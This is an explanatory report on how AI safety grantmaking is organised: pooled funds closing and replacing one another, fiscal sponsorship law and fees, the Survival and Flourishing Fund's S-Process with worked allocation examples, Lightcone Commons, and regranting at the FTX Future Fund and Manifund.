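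Parikh also doubts that more evaluator hours would do much to help the field spend billions of dollars well. He thinks full-time grantmakers rarely understand the work deeply enough and find it hard to back an unfashionable idea or change direction quickly. The fund relied on part-timers partly for this reason. But Bergal's experience suggests that part-timers become unreliable once there are hundreds of applications, and the former manager who replied to her wanted full-time staff. Both problems seem real. A full-time team can answer applicants on time and ask part-time specialists for advice, but someone still has to decide when the team and the specialists disagree.

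The managers believed donors had trusted their particular judgment, so they didn't simply hand over the fund's name. They set aside about $2.8 million for existing applicants and longtermist projects, mostly through the first round of Lightcone Commons, where they would keep the final say. Habryka, one of the managers, also founded Lightcone Commons, which waived its fees on the fund's money to avoid the appearance of a conflict. A commenter pointed out that fees were a smaller worry than personal ties, since many recipients in a field this small will be friends or former colleagues of the people who allocate the money.

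The other $0.9 million went to start the Transformative AI Fund. Its full-time head, Lowe Lundin, previously ran AI grantmaking at Astralis. EA Funds expects most of the fund's grants to be below $150,000 and accepts applications at any time from individuals and from organisations starting something new. Lundin's team argues that large funders rely on others to write the first $25,000 cheque, and that open applications bring in projects that no funder would have thought to request. Luke Muehlhauser takes the opposite approach at Coefficient, starting with a gap that his staff have already identified.

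The new fund can still support policy work and make grants to individuals, so the legal problems that bothered Parikh could return. EA Funds is working on better procedures for them. It has promised quarterly reports, the first before the end of 2026, but by 1 November none of the fund's grants had appeared in EA Funds' public database.

### Small donors and large donors at Longview

Longview Philanthropy started the Emerging Challenges Fund in August 2022 so that anyone could support work on extreme risks from AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons. Longview reports that 2,171 donors gave the fund $1.5 million in 2025, an average of about $690 each. The typical donor probably gave less, since Giving What We Can's pooled fund alone sent about $449,000 that year, plus smaller sums in pounds and euros.

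Longview's grantmakers chose the recipients, and made only six grants in 2025. They looked for organisations whose case most donors could understand, or that would benefit from having many donors instead of one. Donors received a public annual report naming each grantee. The 2024 report, for example, lists $733,000 for six European civil society organisations working on the EU's AI Act and $150,000 for the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technical experts in government.

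People who can give more than $100,000 have access to Longview's private funds. One of these, the Frontier AI Fund, supported 18 organisations in its first nine months. Longview sends reports on these funds to donors but doesn't publish them, which it says lets it support riskier or confidential projects. Large donors therefore get a wider choice of grants than small donors, but less openness.

Longview is closing its public fund. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund*, running it well takes sustained attention, and Longview is better at advising major donors. This is plausible, since the fund's $1.5 million was about 2% of the $75 million Longview directed in 2025, yet the fund had more than two thousand donors. Donations received by 30 September 2026 will go into a final round of grants.

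### Tactical Opportunities and Astralis

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) pools money from several donors to fill urgent gaps. JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at the investment company BlackRock, founded it in 2023 and appears to run it mostly alone. Although the fund is legally a pool, its donors rely mostly on his judgment. It has raised more than $30 million and made more than 150 grants. It has no open application and no formal way to donate, so prospective donors must contact Zhang.

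Little of what AISTOF funds is public. Manifund estimates that AISTOF gave about $15 million in 2025, but the fund's Manifund account shows only $1.75 million of this, across 17 grants. Zhang's donors may know much more.

Astralis consists of a British nonprofit and a Swedish sister foundation, with 12 staff and six board members between them. Its main pooled fund, Shared Horizons, supports work on AI safety and international cooperation in Asia, including China, and on safety and governance in Europe. It doesn't take unsolicited requests for money, and it accepts donations only from people who qualify under its gift policy. Astralis says no single donor dominates its funding. It refuses money from AI companies, governments, and political parties active in AI policy.

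In its first 18 months, Astralis raised and spent more than $30 million on more than 15 grantees, an average of roughly $2 million each. In 2026 it had raised or directed more than $60 million by August and hoped to reach $100 million. These figures come from a job advertisement, since the fund's website gives no totals. Having a dozen donors protects grantees if one leaves, but the public gets no more information than it would from a single rich donor.

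### What remains for someone giving $500

Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give more effectively, assesses other groups' funds before recommending them. In *Risks and Resilience Fund*, it recommends pooled funds over individual charities for most people who want to reduce catastrophic risks. The two funds it had recommended in this area, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Emerging Challenges Fund, are both closing.

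Giving What We Can's Risks and Resilience Fund still takes gifts of any size. According to *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026), some of the money that arrives from October 2026 may go to Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund, if that fund passes an evaluation due by December. Giving What We Can will hold the rest until a wider set of evaluations in early 2027. It had approached eight possible funds and grantmakers, and only the nuclear fund was ready for assessment. Part of a $500 gift made for AI safety today might therefore go to nuclear policy, while the rest is held for several months.

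The Transformative AI Fund is the most direct replacement for the fund that closed. It also accepts donations of $500 and can use the money straight away. But Giving What We Can hasn't evaluated it and doesn't think its 2023 assessment of the old fund carries over to a new team. Giving What We Can is somewhat encouraged that the old managers gave the new fund money they could have granted themselves.

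EA Funds argues that a fund will usually choose better than a small donor would alone. Its staff see thousands of applications, while a small donor tends to hear about organisations with a communications team, which may be the ones that need the money least. A fund also handles checks and payments more cheaply. EA Funds concedes that well-connected donors who know the field may sometimes find something better. It is raising money, so it has an interest in this argument, but its claim that funds hear about more projects seems right.

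Such a donor can give to a researcher's proposal on Manifund or directly to a charity. Until 30 September 2026, some of these gifts could also be matched, because Jaan Tallinn had promised to match outside donations to 29 recipients of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, at rates the recipients chose. A $500 gift could bring a match of $1,500 to the Flourishing Future Foundation, but $125 to the Centre for the Governance of AI. A gift increased the total matching money a charity received only if other donors wouldn't have used up the whole pledge anyway.

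A small gift may also have less effect than it appears to. Giving What We Can's *Longview Philanthropy* warns that major funders often gave less to an organisation after the Emerging Challenges Fund had supported it. The small donor's $500 then frees $500 for the major funder to spend elsewhere. This is fine if the donor trusts that funder's judgment, but otherwise they would do better to look for work the large funders have turned down or can't support.

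### The law of fiscal sponsorship

Under American law, a sponsor can't simply forward a donor's cheque to a researcher. In Revenue Ruling 68-489 (1968), the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) allowed a charity to pay organisations that aren't charities if the charity keeps "control and discretion" over the money, makes sure it serves charitable purposes, and keeps records to prove it.

Suppose a donor sends a sponsor $100,000 for a researcher's work on AI safety. The sponsor can agree to spend the money only on that work, but it must be free to reject the gift or to stop paying if the researcher starts doing work that isn't charitable. It may seldom use this power, but the power is legally important. If the donor could require the sponsor to pay the researcher regardless, the IRS might treat the money as a private gift and deny the donor a tax deduction. A sponsor that repeatedly accepted such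 terms could endanger its own status as a charity.

AI safety projects mostly need to know about two of the six arrangements that lawyer Gregory Colvin describes in his handbook *Fiscal Sponsorship: 6 Ways to Do It Right*.

In Model A, often called comprehensive sponsorship, the project becomes part of the sponsor. The sponsor employs the researcher, signs the contracts, owns the equipment and is liable for the project. This suits a small team that wants to do research and leave the paperwork to the sponsor. The team gives up some independence, since it may have to follow the sponsor's rules on hiring, pay and expenses.

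In Model C, the project stays separate and the sponsor makes grants to it. The project might be a company, a foreign nonprofit or one person. It runs its own payroll, pays its own taxes and carries most of its own legal risk, while the sponsor approves the purpose in advance and checks how the project spends the money. This takes the sponsor less work, and a project with its own legal entity can leave more easily.

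Under either model, the sponsor gives donors receipts and reports the money in its own accounts. A comprehensive sponsor also arranges insurance and staff benefits. Sponsors are especially useful for work abroad. An American private foundation has to do extra checks before paying a foreign organisation, and many donors would rather give to an American charity that handles those checks.

### A $100,000 grant after fees

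Sponsors commonly charge between 5% and 10% of a project's income, and comprehensive sponsorship tends to cost more because the sponsor does more work. At 8%, the sponsor keeps $8,000 of our researcher's $100,000 grant.

If the researcher needs $12,000 for computing, $80,000 remains for employment. An American employer pays 7.65% on top of wages for Social Security and Medicare, so the salary can be at most about $74,300, before health insurance and the researcher's own taxes. A researcher who needs $100,000 after the fee would have to ask for about $108,700. Asking for $108,000 would fall slightly short because the sponsor takes 8% of the whole grant.

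Lightcone Commons normally adds another 5% to its grants to pay for the platform and its evaluators. A funder would then pay $105,000 for the sponsor to receive $100,000 and the project to have $92,000 to spend. However, Lightcone Commons can pay people without charitable status, so some of its grantees won't need a sponsor. Funders may also limit the overhead they cover. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports research on emerging technologies, capped overhead at 10% in a call for AI projects that closed in October 2026, which could be a problem for a project whose sponsor charges more.

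A fiscal sponsor's fee is often good value for a single researcher, because setting up a charity takes months of applications and running one requires annual filings, a board and bookkeeping. The fee becomes harder to justify as a project grows, since 8% of a $2 million budget is $160,000, enough to employ someone to do the administration. Some sponsors lower their rates for large projects for this reason.

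### Sponsored projects in the 2025 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists a receiving charity for each of its 88 recommended grants, which total $34.33 million. For 34 of the grants (39%), worth about $11.9 million (35% of the money), the recipient was to be an intermediary, a separate organisation that would support the named project. This count excludes universities and organisations' own teams.

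| Receiving charity | Grants | Amount recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Ashgro | 8 | $1.61 million |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | 4 | $1.20 million |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | 3 | $1.23 million |
| Epistea | 3 | $0.86 million |
| Players Philanthropy Fund | 3 | $0.49 million |
| The Hack Foundation | 2 | $1.78 million |
| Rethink Priorities | 2 | $0.90 million |
| Others | 9 | $3.84 million |

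The amounts include money that depended on matching donations. One of Ashgro's eight grants, for the Eisenstat Research Program, was to be split equally between Ashgro and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose share is in the last row.

The list doesn't describe the contracts, so 34 is an upper estimate of the number of sponsorships in the strict sense. For instance, Founders Pledge, Inc. was to receive $565,000 for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, an established British organisation that probably needed an American charity to receive the gift more than it needed a legal home.

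Ashgro specialises in hosting AI safety projects, while the Hack Foundation also runs a network of coding clubs for teenagers. Other sponsors work in the same field as the projects they host. Lightcone Infrastructure, for example, was to receive $1.31 million for itself in this round, plus the money for its four hosted projects. Such a host probably understands the research better than a general sponsor, but it may be competing with the projects it hosts for the same funders.

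### When a sponsor refuses or fails

A sponsor's refusal can stop a grant that everyone else supports. The Survival and Flourishing Fund warns that some recommendations may never become grants if they are too difficult to arrange. A researcher whose sponsor refuses can look for another, and the fund expects some applicants to change sponsors after it announces its list. Changing sponsors takes time, and a project with no savings might not be able to wait.

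Pressure from a host can also affect which grants a fund makes without any formal refusal. As early as April 2019, the Long-Term Future Fund described its choices as recommendations that the Centre for Effective Altruism still had to check. By the time the fund closed, Parikh was avoiding some grants before they reached that check, so a list of rejected grants would not include them.

A sponsor's collapse is less common but can do more harm. Under comprehensive sponsorship, the sponsor legally owns the project's money. The law restricts the use of money given for a particular purpose, but this gives the project little protection if the sponsor has already spent it. The San Francisco Parks Alliance, which sponsored dozens of neighbourhood groups, closed in 2025 after using at least $3.8 million of restricted money for other expenses. Projects that share a sponsor can also suffer from each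 other's lawsuits and debts. This was one of the dangers that led Effective Ventures to separate its projects after FTX collapsed.

A fund can survive the orderly closure of its administrator. The Meridian Institute was the first administrator of the AI Safety Fund, which belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In June 2025 the institute announced that it was shutting down. The forum took over the work itself and announced more grantees in December. A single researcher has no such body to take over, so before signing it is worth asking whether the sponsor keeps restricted money in a separate account, how many months of its own costs it has in reserve, and whether the project can take its remaining money to another charity if it leaves.

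## How the S-Process turns estimates into grants

The Long-Term Future Fund averaged its managers' scores, so an application that one manager loved and two others doubted would usually fail. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) tries to fund projects that at least one evaluator is excited about. Jaan Tallinn, Oliver Habryka and the AI researcher Andrew Critch developed the procedure it uses, the S-Process. According to *SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations*, the S stands for "simulation", because evaluators and funders work in an app that simulates the grants their estimates would produce.

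### From curves to dollars

Evaluators in the S-Process estimate a project's marginal utility, the value of the next dollar given to it, rather than proposing a grant size. Marginal utility usually falls as the project receives more money. A small research group might need its first $100,000 to stay open but spend its fifth $100,000 on a nicer office.

A round goes roughly like this:

1. Evaluators skim the applications, say which ones they want to investigate, and disclose any conflicts of interest. Their colleagues can vote to exclude them from judging a particular group.
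2. Each evaluator draws a curve for every project they assess. They choose the value of the first dollar, the amount at which another dollar would be worth nothing, and, if they like, how the curve bends in between. The software doesn't allow a curve to rise.
3. The evaluators read each other's notes and meet to discuss them. The app shows where their curves differ most, which tells them what to argue about. They then revise their curves.
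4. The funder reads the notes or watches recordings of the meetings, and draws the same kind of curve for each evaluator. This curve gives the value of letting that person direct the next dollar.
5. The software hands out the money in small steps of, say, $1,000. Each step goes to the evaluator the funder most wants to defer to at that point, and then to the project that evaluator values most at that point.
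6. The funder looks at the result and can change it.

### A round with $700,000

Suppose two evaluators are considering projects A, B and C. Let x be the amount a project has received so far, in units of $100,000. Evaluator 1 values the next dollar for A at 10 − 2x and for B at 8 − x, and sees no value in C. Evaluator 2 values only C, at 9 − 2x.

If the funder trusts only evaluator 1, the first $100,000 goes to A, because A's next dollar is worth more than B's until then. The two projects share the rest, and A ends up with $300,000 and B with $400,000. At that point, the next dollar for either would be worth 4.

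Now suppose the funder trusts both evaluators, but evaluator 1 slightly more. The funder values deferring to evaluator 1 at 10 − y and to evaluator 2 at 9 − y, where y is the amount each has already directed, again in units of $100,000. Evaluator 1 directs the first $100,000, and then they take turns. Evaluator 1 directs $400,000 in total and splits it equally between A and B. Evaluator 2 gives the other $300,000 to C.

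The funder could instead average the two evaluators' curves, which gives 5 − x for A, 4 − x/2 for B and 4.5 − x for C. The money then runs out when the next dollar for each project is worth 2.625.

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 alone | $300,000 | $400,000 | $0 |
| Delegating $400,000 and $300,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| Averaging the curves | $237,500 | $275,000 | $187,500 |

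Averaging reduces C's grant by more than a third, because evaluator 1 places no value on C and so the average is half of evaluator 2's estimate. The effect is stronger on a larger panel. If five evaluators shared evaluator 1's views and only one shared evaluator 2's, the average value of C's first dollar would be 1.5. The next dollar to A or B would still be worth about 3.3 when the money ran out, so C would get nothing. If the funder instead delegated equal shares to the six evaluators, the one who liked C could still give it about $117,000.

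Delegation also lets evaluators use different scales. If evaluator 2 multiplied all her numbers by ten, she would still give her $300,000 to C. With simple averaging, the same change would raise C's grant from $187,500 to about $416,000.

But delegation can miss a project that every evaluator likes if none of them ranks it first. For example, three evaluators might each value a different favourite at 10 per dollar and the other two favourites at nothing, while all three value a fourth project at 7. If the favourites can use all the money, the fourth project gets nothing, even though its average value is more than twice as high as theirs.

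Delegation also doesn't distinguish between useless and harmful. Evaluator 1 gives C nothing whether they consider it useless or harmful, and evaluator 2's money still goes to C. The fund lets evaluators publicly disown a grant, but this doesn't stop it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) marks a $119,000 recommendation for the Charter Cities Institute as disowned by two evaluators.

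### Three tracks and an artificial evaluator

In 2025 the fund ran one round for Tallinn with twelve human evaluators, six of them in the Main Track. Three in the Freedom Track looked for ways to prevent AI from concentrating authority, and three in the Fairness Track looked for ways to help people with little power. Applicants could flag their project for one of the specialised tracks, but evaluators in any track could fund any eligible project. Eligibility normally required a Speculation Grant, a smaller and faster grant covered in the next section.

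The fund also used a simulated evaluator, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, which averaged all the human evaluators' curves with equal weight. Tallinn could let it direct part of the money, just as he could with a human evaluator. This gave widely liked second choices a chance at funding without making every project depend on the average.

The round recommended $34.33 million, well above the fund's estimate of $10 million to $20 million. The fund often underestimates. For example, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists $21 million for the first half of 2023, against an estimate of $10 million. My example fixed the budget in advance, but in a real round the funder decides the total at the end, after seeing how good the applications are.

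Three organisations show how far the tracks' recommendations could differ. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues for halting the development of superhuman AI. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) does policy research, and FAR.AI does mostly technical research.

| Recommended by | MIRI | GovAI | FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $46,000 | $0 | $63,000 |
| Freedom Track | $1,561,000 | $7,000 | $10,000 |
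| Fairness Track | $0 | $318,000 | $170,000 |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | $0 | $431,000 | $676,000 |
| Total | $1,607,000 | $756,000 | $919,000 |

MIRI got 97% of its money from the Freedom Track and nothing from the average, much like project C on a panel of six. Conflicts of interest may explain part of the gap, since two Main Track evaluators, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, were leaders of MIRI and had good reason to stay out of the decision about its funding. FAR.AI, by contrast, got most of its money from the average, so evaluators probably agreed that it was good, but few preferred it to their own favourites.

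A zero in this table can mean that a track's evaluators valued a group but saw better uses for their own shares, as may have happened with GovAI in the Main Track.

### Matching pledges

Tallinn's pledges to match outside donations were new in 2025 and made up about $9.7 million of the round, or 28%. MIRI, GovAI and FAR.AI got everything beyond their Speculation Grants as matching pledges.

The algorithm gave a boost to applicants who accepted pledges, because it took account of the outside money they would have to raise. For example, by evaluator 1's curve, an ordinary grant of $100,000 to Project A is worth 9 units, the area under the curve from x = 0 to x = 1. If the $100,000 is instead a one-to-one pledge, A must raise another $100,000 to claim it. The combined $200,000 is worth 16 units, so Tallinn's $100,000 looks almost 80% more valuable. The fund's own formula may be different, but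 a boost of this kind assumes that the pledge brings in the outside donation. If A would have raised that money anyway, Tallinn's contribution only moves A from $100,000 to $200,000, which is worth 7 units, less than the 9 that the ordinary grant seemed to be worth.

The matching rate also affects an applicant's risk. To claim all of a $300,000 pledge, an applicant needs $100,000 from other donors if the pledge pays three dollars for each dollar given, or $600,000 if it pays 50 cents. A low rate requires more money from outside donors, which presumably earns a larger boost, but the applicant may never collect the full amount.

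Evaluators seem to have found matching confusing. A Main Track evaluator from the 2026 round writes in *SFF is very suboptimal* that matching is a good idea with a messy implementation. The fund explained the details only at the end, and he expected that several evaluators had left the settings at their default values, in which case some pledges reflected those defaults more than anyone's judgment.

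### The 2026 round

With Moskovitz as a second funder, the 2026 round totaled $63.13 million across 115 grants, according to Manifund's latest count from the fund's site. This is more than twice the top of the fund's $14 million to $28 million estimate. The total excludes three smaller rounds, on climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement, which have their own evaluators. The fund expected to announce those rounds in November.

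| Recommended by | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $11.78 million | $14.97 million | $13.49 million |
| Freedom Track | $3.29 million | $13.99 million | $31.22 million |
| Fairness Track | $2.26 million | $1.80 million | $8.02 million |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | $1.69 million | $3.58 million | $10.40 million |
| Total | $19.01 million | $34.33 million | $63.13 million |

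The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected the Freedom Track to recommend $2 million to $4 million, but the track recommended almost eight times the upper figure. The Main Track's recommendations fell within the fund's estimate of $10 million to $20 million. The Freedom Track had three evaluators and the Main Track had six, so recommendations averaged about $10.4 million per evaluator in the Freedom Track and $2.2 million in the Main Track.

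Tallinn and Moskovitz probably relied on the Freedom Track evaluators for half of the 2026 round because they particularly trusted one or more of the three, not because they had decided to spend that much on freedom. The totals are grouped by who recommended the money, and evaluators can recommend applications on other subjects. In 2025, the Freedom Track evaluators recommended $13.99 million, while all the applications flagged for freedom, including those also flagged for fairness, received $11.82 million from every track combined. Delegation is supposed to let funders act on such trust, but it means that half of a $63 million round depended on three people's views.

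### Recommended by evaluators, refused by the fund

Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), which runs the fund, refused to forward some grants evaluators recommended in 2026. Its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, acknowledged on 9 September that the process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. SFC doesn't want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI.

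SFC asked an Advisory Organizations Panel to review 30 to 35 proposed grants. Nine organisations took part, and each could give a positive or negative opinion or abstain. Four agreed to be named: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation.

People disagreed about how much power the panel had, and SFC was partly to blame. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), early messages to evaluators said the panel voted on grants and could veto them. SFC now calls this a miscommunication and says the panel only ever gave advice. The panel's role may formally have been advisory, but SFC used its advice to choose which grants to refuse. SFC also usually shows evaluators how many opinions were positive and how many were negative, and an evaluator who sees seven negative ones might well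 lower their own curve.

The panel's members also have their own interests. SFC invited groups it had previously recommended for funding or worked with, and particularly wanted groups active in the same areas as the proposed grants. Three of the four named members received recommendations in the 2025 round, worth about $2 million in total. Members are probably good at spotting harm in their own field, but they may be judging competitors for the same money. SFC doesn't tell applicants or evaluators how each organisation voted, which lets members speak freely but makes any bias hard to notice.

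Still, SFC was responding to a gap in the S-Process. Even if five evaluators think a project is dangerous, a sixth can fund it, and someone probably should be able to object. The objection would be easier to defend if SFC had settled its rules before evaluators spent months on the applications. Another evaluator from the 2026 round, commenting on the critical post, said the fund had asked him to delay writing about what worried him most until it finished its policy in September.

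John Wentworth, for whom the fund had also recommended $258,000 in 2025, lost his new recommendation even later, on 3 October, three days after the public announcement. Neither the evaluators' curves nor the panel had prevented the grant.

### Thirty hours for 200 applications

The 2026 round had about 200 applications, up from about 120 the year before. The fund told evaluators to expect 30 hours of work, which is about nine minutes per application if divided evenly.

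According to *SFF is very suboptimal*, the fund asked evaluators to spend one hour skimming 150 to 200 applications and scoring their interest in each, which is about 20 seconds per application. The critic doubts that he read any application in full and says evaluators often relied on AI summaries. SFC replied that evaluators had to form opinions on only 50 applications and could divide up the rest. That would allow 36 minutes for each of the 50, before any meetings.

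The shortage of time can affect the curves. One evaluator's curves implied that no applicant could do any good with more than $1.7 million. The evaluator changed some of them after the critic, a colleague, objected. An evaluator who thought he might be the person in question said the cap made more sense in context. A cap like this hardly affects a group that needs $200,000, but it can limit a large organisation's grant however well the organisation would spend the money. The critic caught this mistake in discussion but thinks most such mistakes are harder to see.

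Zvi (2026) gives a more favourable account in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*. He has evaluated for the fund four times and sometimes spent several times the expected 30 hours. He agrees with the specific criticisms and says nobody can keep 200 applications in their head, but he found the 2026 tools better than earlier ones and remains positive about the fund overall. The critic, who hadn't yet seen the final grants, makes an informed guess that the fund's grants achieve more than half of what a better system could achieve with the same budget.

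Applicants also have to fill in a long form and then wait about five months from the deadline. The process runs once a year. SFC says that Speculation Grants shorten the wait for many applicants and that a simpler form would attract more careless applications. One commenter found the form easy compared with the American medical research grant applications they were used to, which can exceed 100 pages.

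Uncertainty about the result may matter more than the longer wait. MIRI's recommendation rose from $54,000 in 2024 to $1.6 million in 2025, while the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's fell from $1.08 million to $565,000. Their needs may have changed, and Tallinn had more to give in 2025. But most of the named evaluators were also new, and nobody on the panel is responsible for following an organisation from one year to the next. A group that hires staff after a good round could find that nobody on the next panel strongly supports its work.

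### What Lightcone Commons changes

Habryka built Lightcone Commons to keep the S-Process while removing much of this work. Applicants answer four questions about what they are doing, what they would do with money, who is involved, and practical details such as legal status. Evaluators don't have to look at every application, which saves them time but means that an unfamiliar project may never get a careful reading.

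In his launch post, *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka says that when two funders want to support the same project, they pay in proportion to their total budgets. If one has $10 million to give and the other has $5 million, they pay about $67,000 and $33,000 of the project's first $100,000. If only the smaller funder wants the project to receive $150,000, that funder pays the remaining $50,000.

Funders can see the applications and most evaluations before they commit any money. They can bring their own evaluators, or choose projects themselves without any. Habryka suggests that funders spend about 10 hours if they need to decide which evaluators to trust, and about 50 if they want to choose projects directly. If a funder changes their allocation at the end of a round, all the others get a chance to change theirs, and the round closes only when everyone approves. Funders then have two months to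 pay, and Habryka will ban any who don't.

Nobody on the platform can block another funder's grant. Lightcone's nonprofit and company can refuse to handle a payment, but the funder can then pay the recipient directly. A project that SFC considers too inflammatory could therefore still get money from Tallinn or Moskovitz through Lightcone Commons, if either wanted to fund it.

The platform gets 3 percentage points of the 5% fee, and the evaluators whose recommendations funders follow get the other 2. At full rates, a $45 million round would bring in $1.35 million for the platform and $900,000 for the evaluators, or about $60,000 for each of the 15 evaluators. The real figures are probably lower, because large funders get a discount and the Long-Term Future Fund pays nothing. Paying evaluators this way rewards them for work that funders find useful, but it also gives them a reason to recommend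 grants that funders already favor.

At launch, Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. His tentative list of funders included $10 million from Tallinn, if others matched it, and about $5 million from Moskovitz. Two anonymous donors had offered at least $5 million between them. The Long-Term Future Fund and its offshoot, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, had each offered about $2 million, and two individuals had offered smaller sums. By 1 November the expected total had risen to about $45 million, but the site no longer listed amounts for most funders, so it's unclear who accounted for the increase.

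Lightcone Commons had aimed to announce its recommendations by 22 October. On 1 November the round appeared to be over, but Manifund found no list of grants. The same day, the prediction-market company Manifold Markets announced that funders on the platform had decided to give it $275,000. One grant is too little evidence to judge whether the shorter process leads to better choices. The platform planned to close a second round in mid-December and eventually to run one every month.

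### Strategic scoring

An evaluator can sometimes gain by hiding an interest in a project, though not by using bigger numbers. Suppose two evaluators with equal budgets both want a project to have $100,000. If both are honest, each pays $50,000. If one pretends not to care, the other pays the full $100,000, and the one who pretended has $50,000 more for something else. If both pretend, the project gets nothing.

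The software doesn't let curves rise, so an evaluator can't leave a project's first $100,000 to others by placing no value on it and a high value on the next $100,000. They can still underrate a project that they expect others to fund.

Zvi thinks evaluators can game the system a little, but not without making it obvious, and he credits the Survival and Flourishing Fund with shutting out people who try. Funders can compare an evaluator's curves with their notes and defer less to anyone who seems dishonest. This check works best when a few people know each other and expect to work together again. It may work less well on an open platform with many funders, or when nobody has time to read the notes on 200 applications.

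Evaluators also compete for the funder's trust. The critic noticed that evaluators who spent more time on the round tended to get larger budgets. This encourages careful work, but it also favours people who argue well, whether or not their grants turn out well.

### Shared blind spots

The S-Process protects a minority opinion only if someone on the panel holds it. Tallinn helps choose the evaluators, and some serve repeatedly. Soares and Zvi evaluated for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025, Scott Alexander did in 2024, and all three are among the fifteen evaluators at Lightcone Commons. An applicant they misjudge at one organization may face them again at the other.

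Panel members can share a factual mistake as well as a taste. The critic thinks evaluators give too little weight to what Good Ventures would fund anyway. In the worked example, A's first dollar is worth 10 and B's is worth 8, so A comes first. But if Good Ventures is about to give A $300,000, A's next dollar is worth only 4, and B should come first. An evaluator who doesn't know about the Good Ventures grant will still rank A first, and discussion won't help if nobody else knows either. Moskovitz could then pay through the S-Process for something his own foundation would have covered.

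Letting one enthusiast fund a project also raises the chance that a bad project gets funded. If twelve people judge a weak project and one overrates it, that person's money can be enough to fund it. Discussion should catch some of these errors, but only if someone else has investigated the same project. The risk is greatest with applicants whom other funders have refused for good reasons that the evaluators haven't heard.

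### The funder's last word

The Survival and Flourishing Fund explains that Tallinn and Moskovitz can drop a grant that the evaluators recommended, or make one that the S-Process as a whole didn't endorse. The funder therefore kept final control over Evaluator 2's $300,000 for project C. She had that money because the funder drew a curve in her favour, and the funder could have redrawn it after seeing what she chose.

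The fund doesn't publish the curves or a list of the funders' final changes, so outsiders can't tell how often this happens. If funders made changes often, the evaluators would be closer to ordinary advisers, whatever the algorithm does. The critical post nevertheless counts the funders' control as a strength. A foundation's staff can gradually come to spend a donor's money on their own priorities, and the post describes the S-Process as good at preventing that.

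## Regranting, in which individuals decide alone

A donor who uses regrantors gives up most of the control that Tallinn and Moskovitz keep over the S-Process. A regrantor gets a budget in advance and can approve a grant without persuading anyone else.

When a regrantor chooses a grant, whoever holds the money checks that it is legal and unlikely to do harm, but normally doesn't consider whether a different grant would be better. An adviser's client or an S-Process funder can reject a grant because they prefer another one.

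### The Future Fund's programme

The FTX Future Fund pioneered this model in February 2022, when it invited 21 people to make grants from budgets of mostly $250,000 to a few million dollars within about six months. It wanted to find grants that its staff would otherwise miss, so it leaned towards people without easy access to money and discouraged grants to organisations that similar funders already supported. It paid regrantors according to the volume and quality of their grants, and didn't plan to publish their names.

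*Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) describes how the programme soon grew. By April it had more than 100 regrantors, with budgets starting at $100,000, and the fund had set aside more than $100 million for them. Another 50 or more "grant recommenders" had no budget but could suggest grants through a simple form. The fund assigned these roles partly at random because it wanted to try several versions of the programme.

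Staff screened each grant for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and usually approved it within 72 hours. They approved one in less than 24 hours. A regrantor had read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by a law student, Braden Leach, and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity. A law firm needed Leach's answer to a job offer, and he took the $175,000 grant instead.

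By mid-June 2022, regrantors had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million. Sixty of these, worth about $11 million, were in AI. Most of the 168 were small, but eleven of at least $500,000 accounted for about $23 million of the total. One was $5 million for Ought, which was building a research assistant based on language models.

Beckstead and colleagues were more excited about regranting than about anything else they had tried. Most of the grants were opportunities they wouldn't have known about, and regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar as their open call for applications. But they said that for about 80% of the money, they would probably have been happy to make the grant without deferring to the regrantor. The programme therefore probably contributed more by finding projects than by backing ones the staff would have turned down.

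More than half of the regrantors had made no grants, while a few had spent their whole budgets and received more money. The people who ran the programme gave the favourable verdict only about four months after launching it. The fund planned a fuller review after the trial ended in the autumn, but FTX went bankrupt in November.

### How a Manifund grant works

Austin Chen, who started Manifund, had benefited from the FTX programme when a Future Fund regrantor's offer began the first investment round of his earlier company, Manifold Markets. In May 2023 Manifund met an anonymous donor, "D", who wanted to fund a similar programme with about $1.5 million. D chose five well-known regrantors with budgets of up to about $400,000 each. Manifund gave eleven more people budgets of about $50,000 each, mostly out of its own grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and deliberately included some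 with little experience of grantmaking.

A grant to Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher who studied the internal workings of AI models, shows how the process works:

1. Bloom posted a public proposal with a minimum funding goal. A minimum is useful to someone who needs $30,000 to leave a job, because $5,000 would be no help to them.
2. Marcus Abramovitch, a regrantor, offered $25,000 and explained why in public. He pointed to Bloom's widely used software, his teaching and a recommendation from the researcher Neel Nanda.
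3. Members of the public could add money. Dylan Mavrides gave $25,000 of his own, which completed the minimum, as Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)* reported.
4. Manifund checks that it can legally make such a grant, gets an agreement signed and sends the money.

Manifund can also pay companies, as its *Why self-fund your regranting* explains. For example, JueYan Zhang of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund used his account to lend $400,000 to Ink & Switch. If a company repays a loan or an investment pays off, the money normally goes back to the regrantor's account to fund something else.

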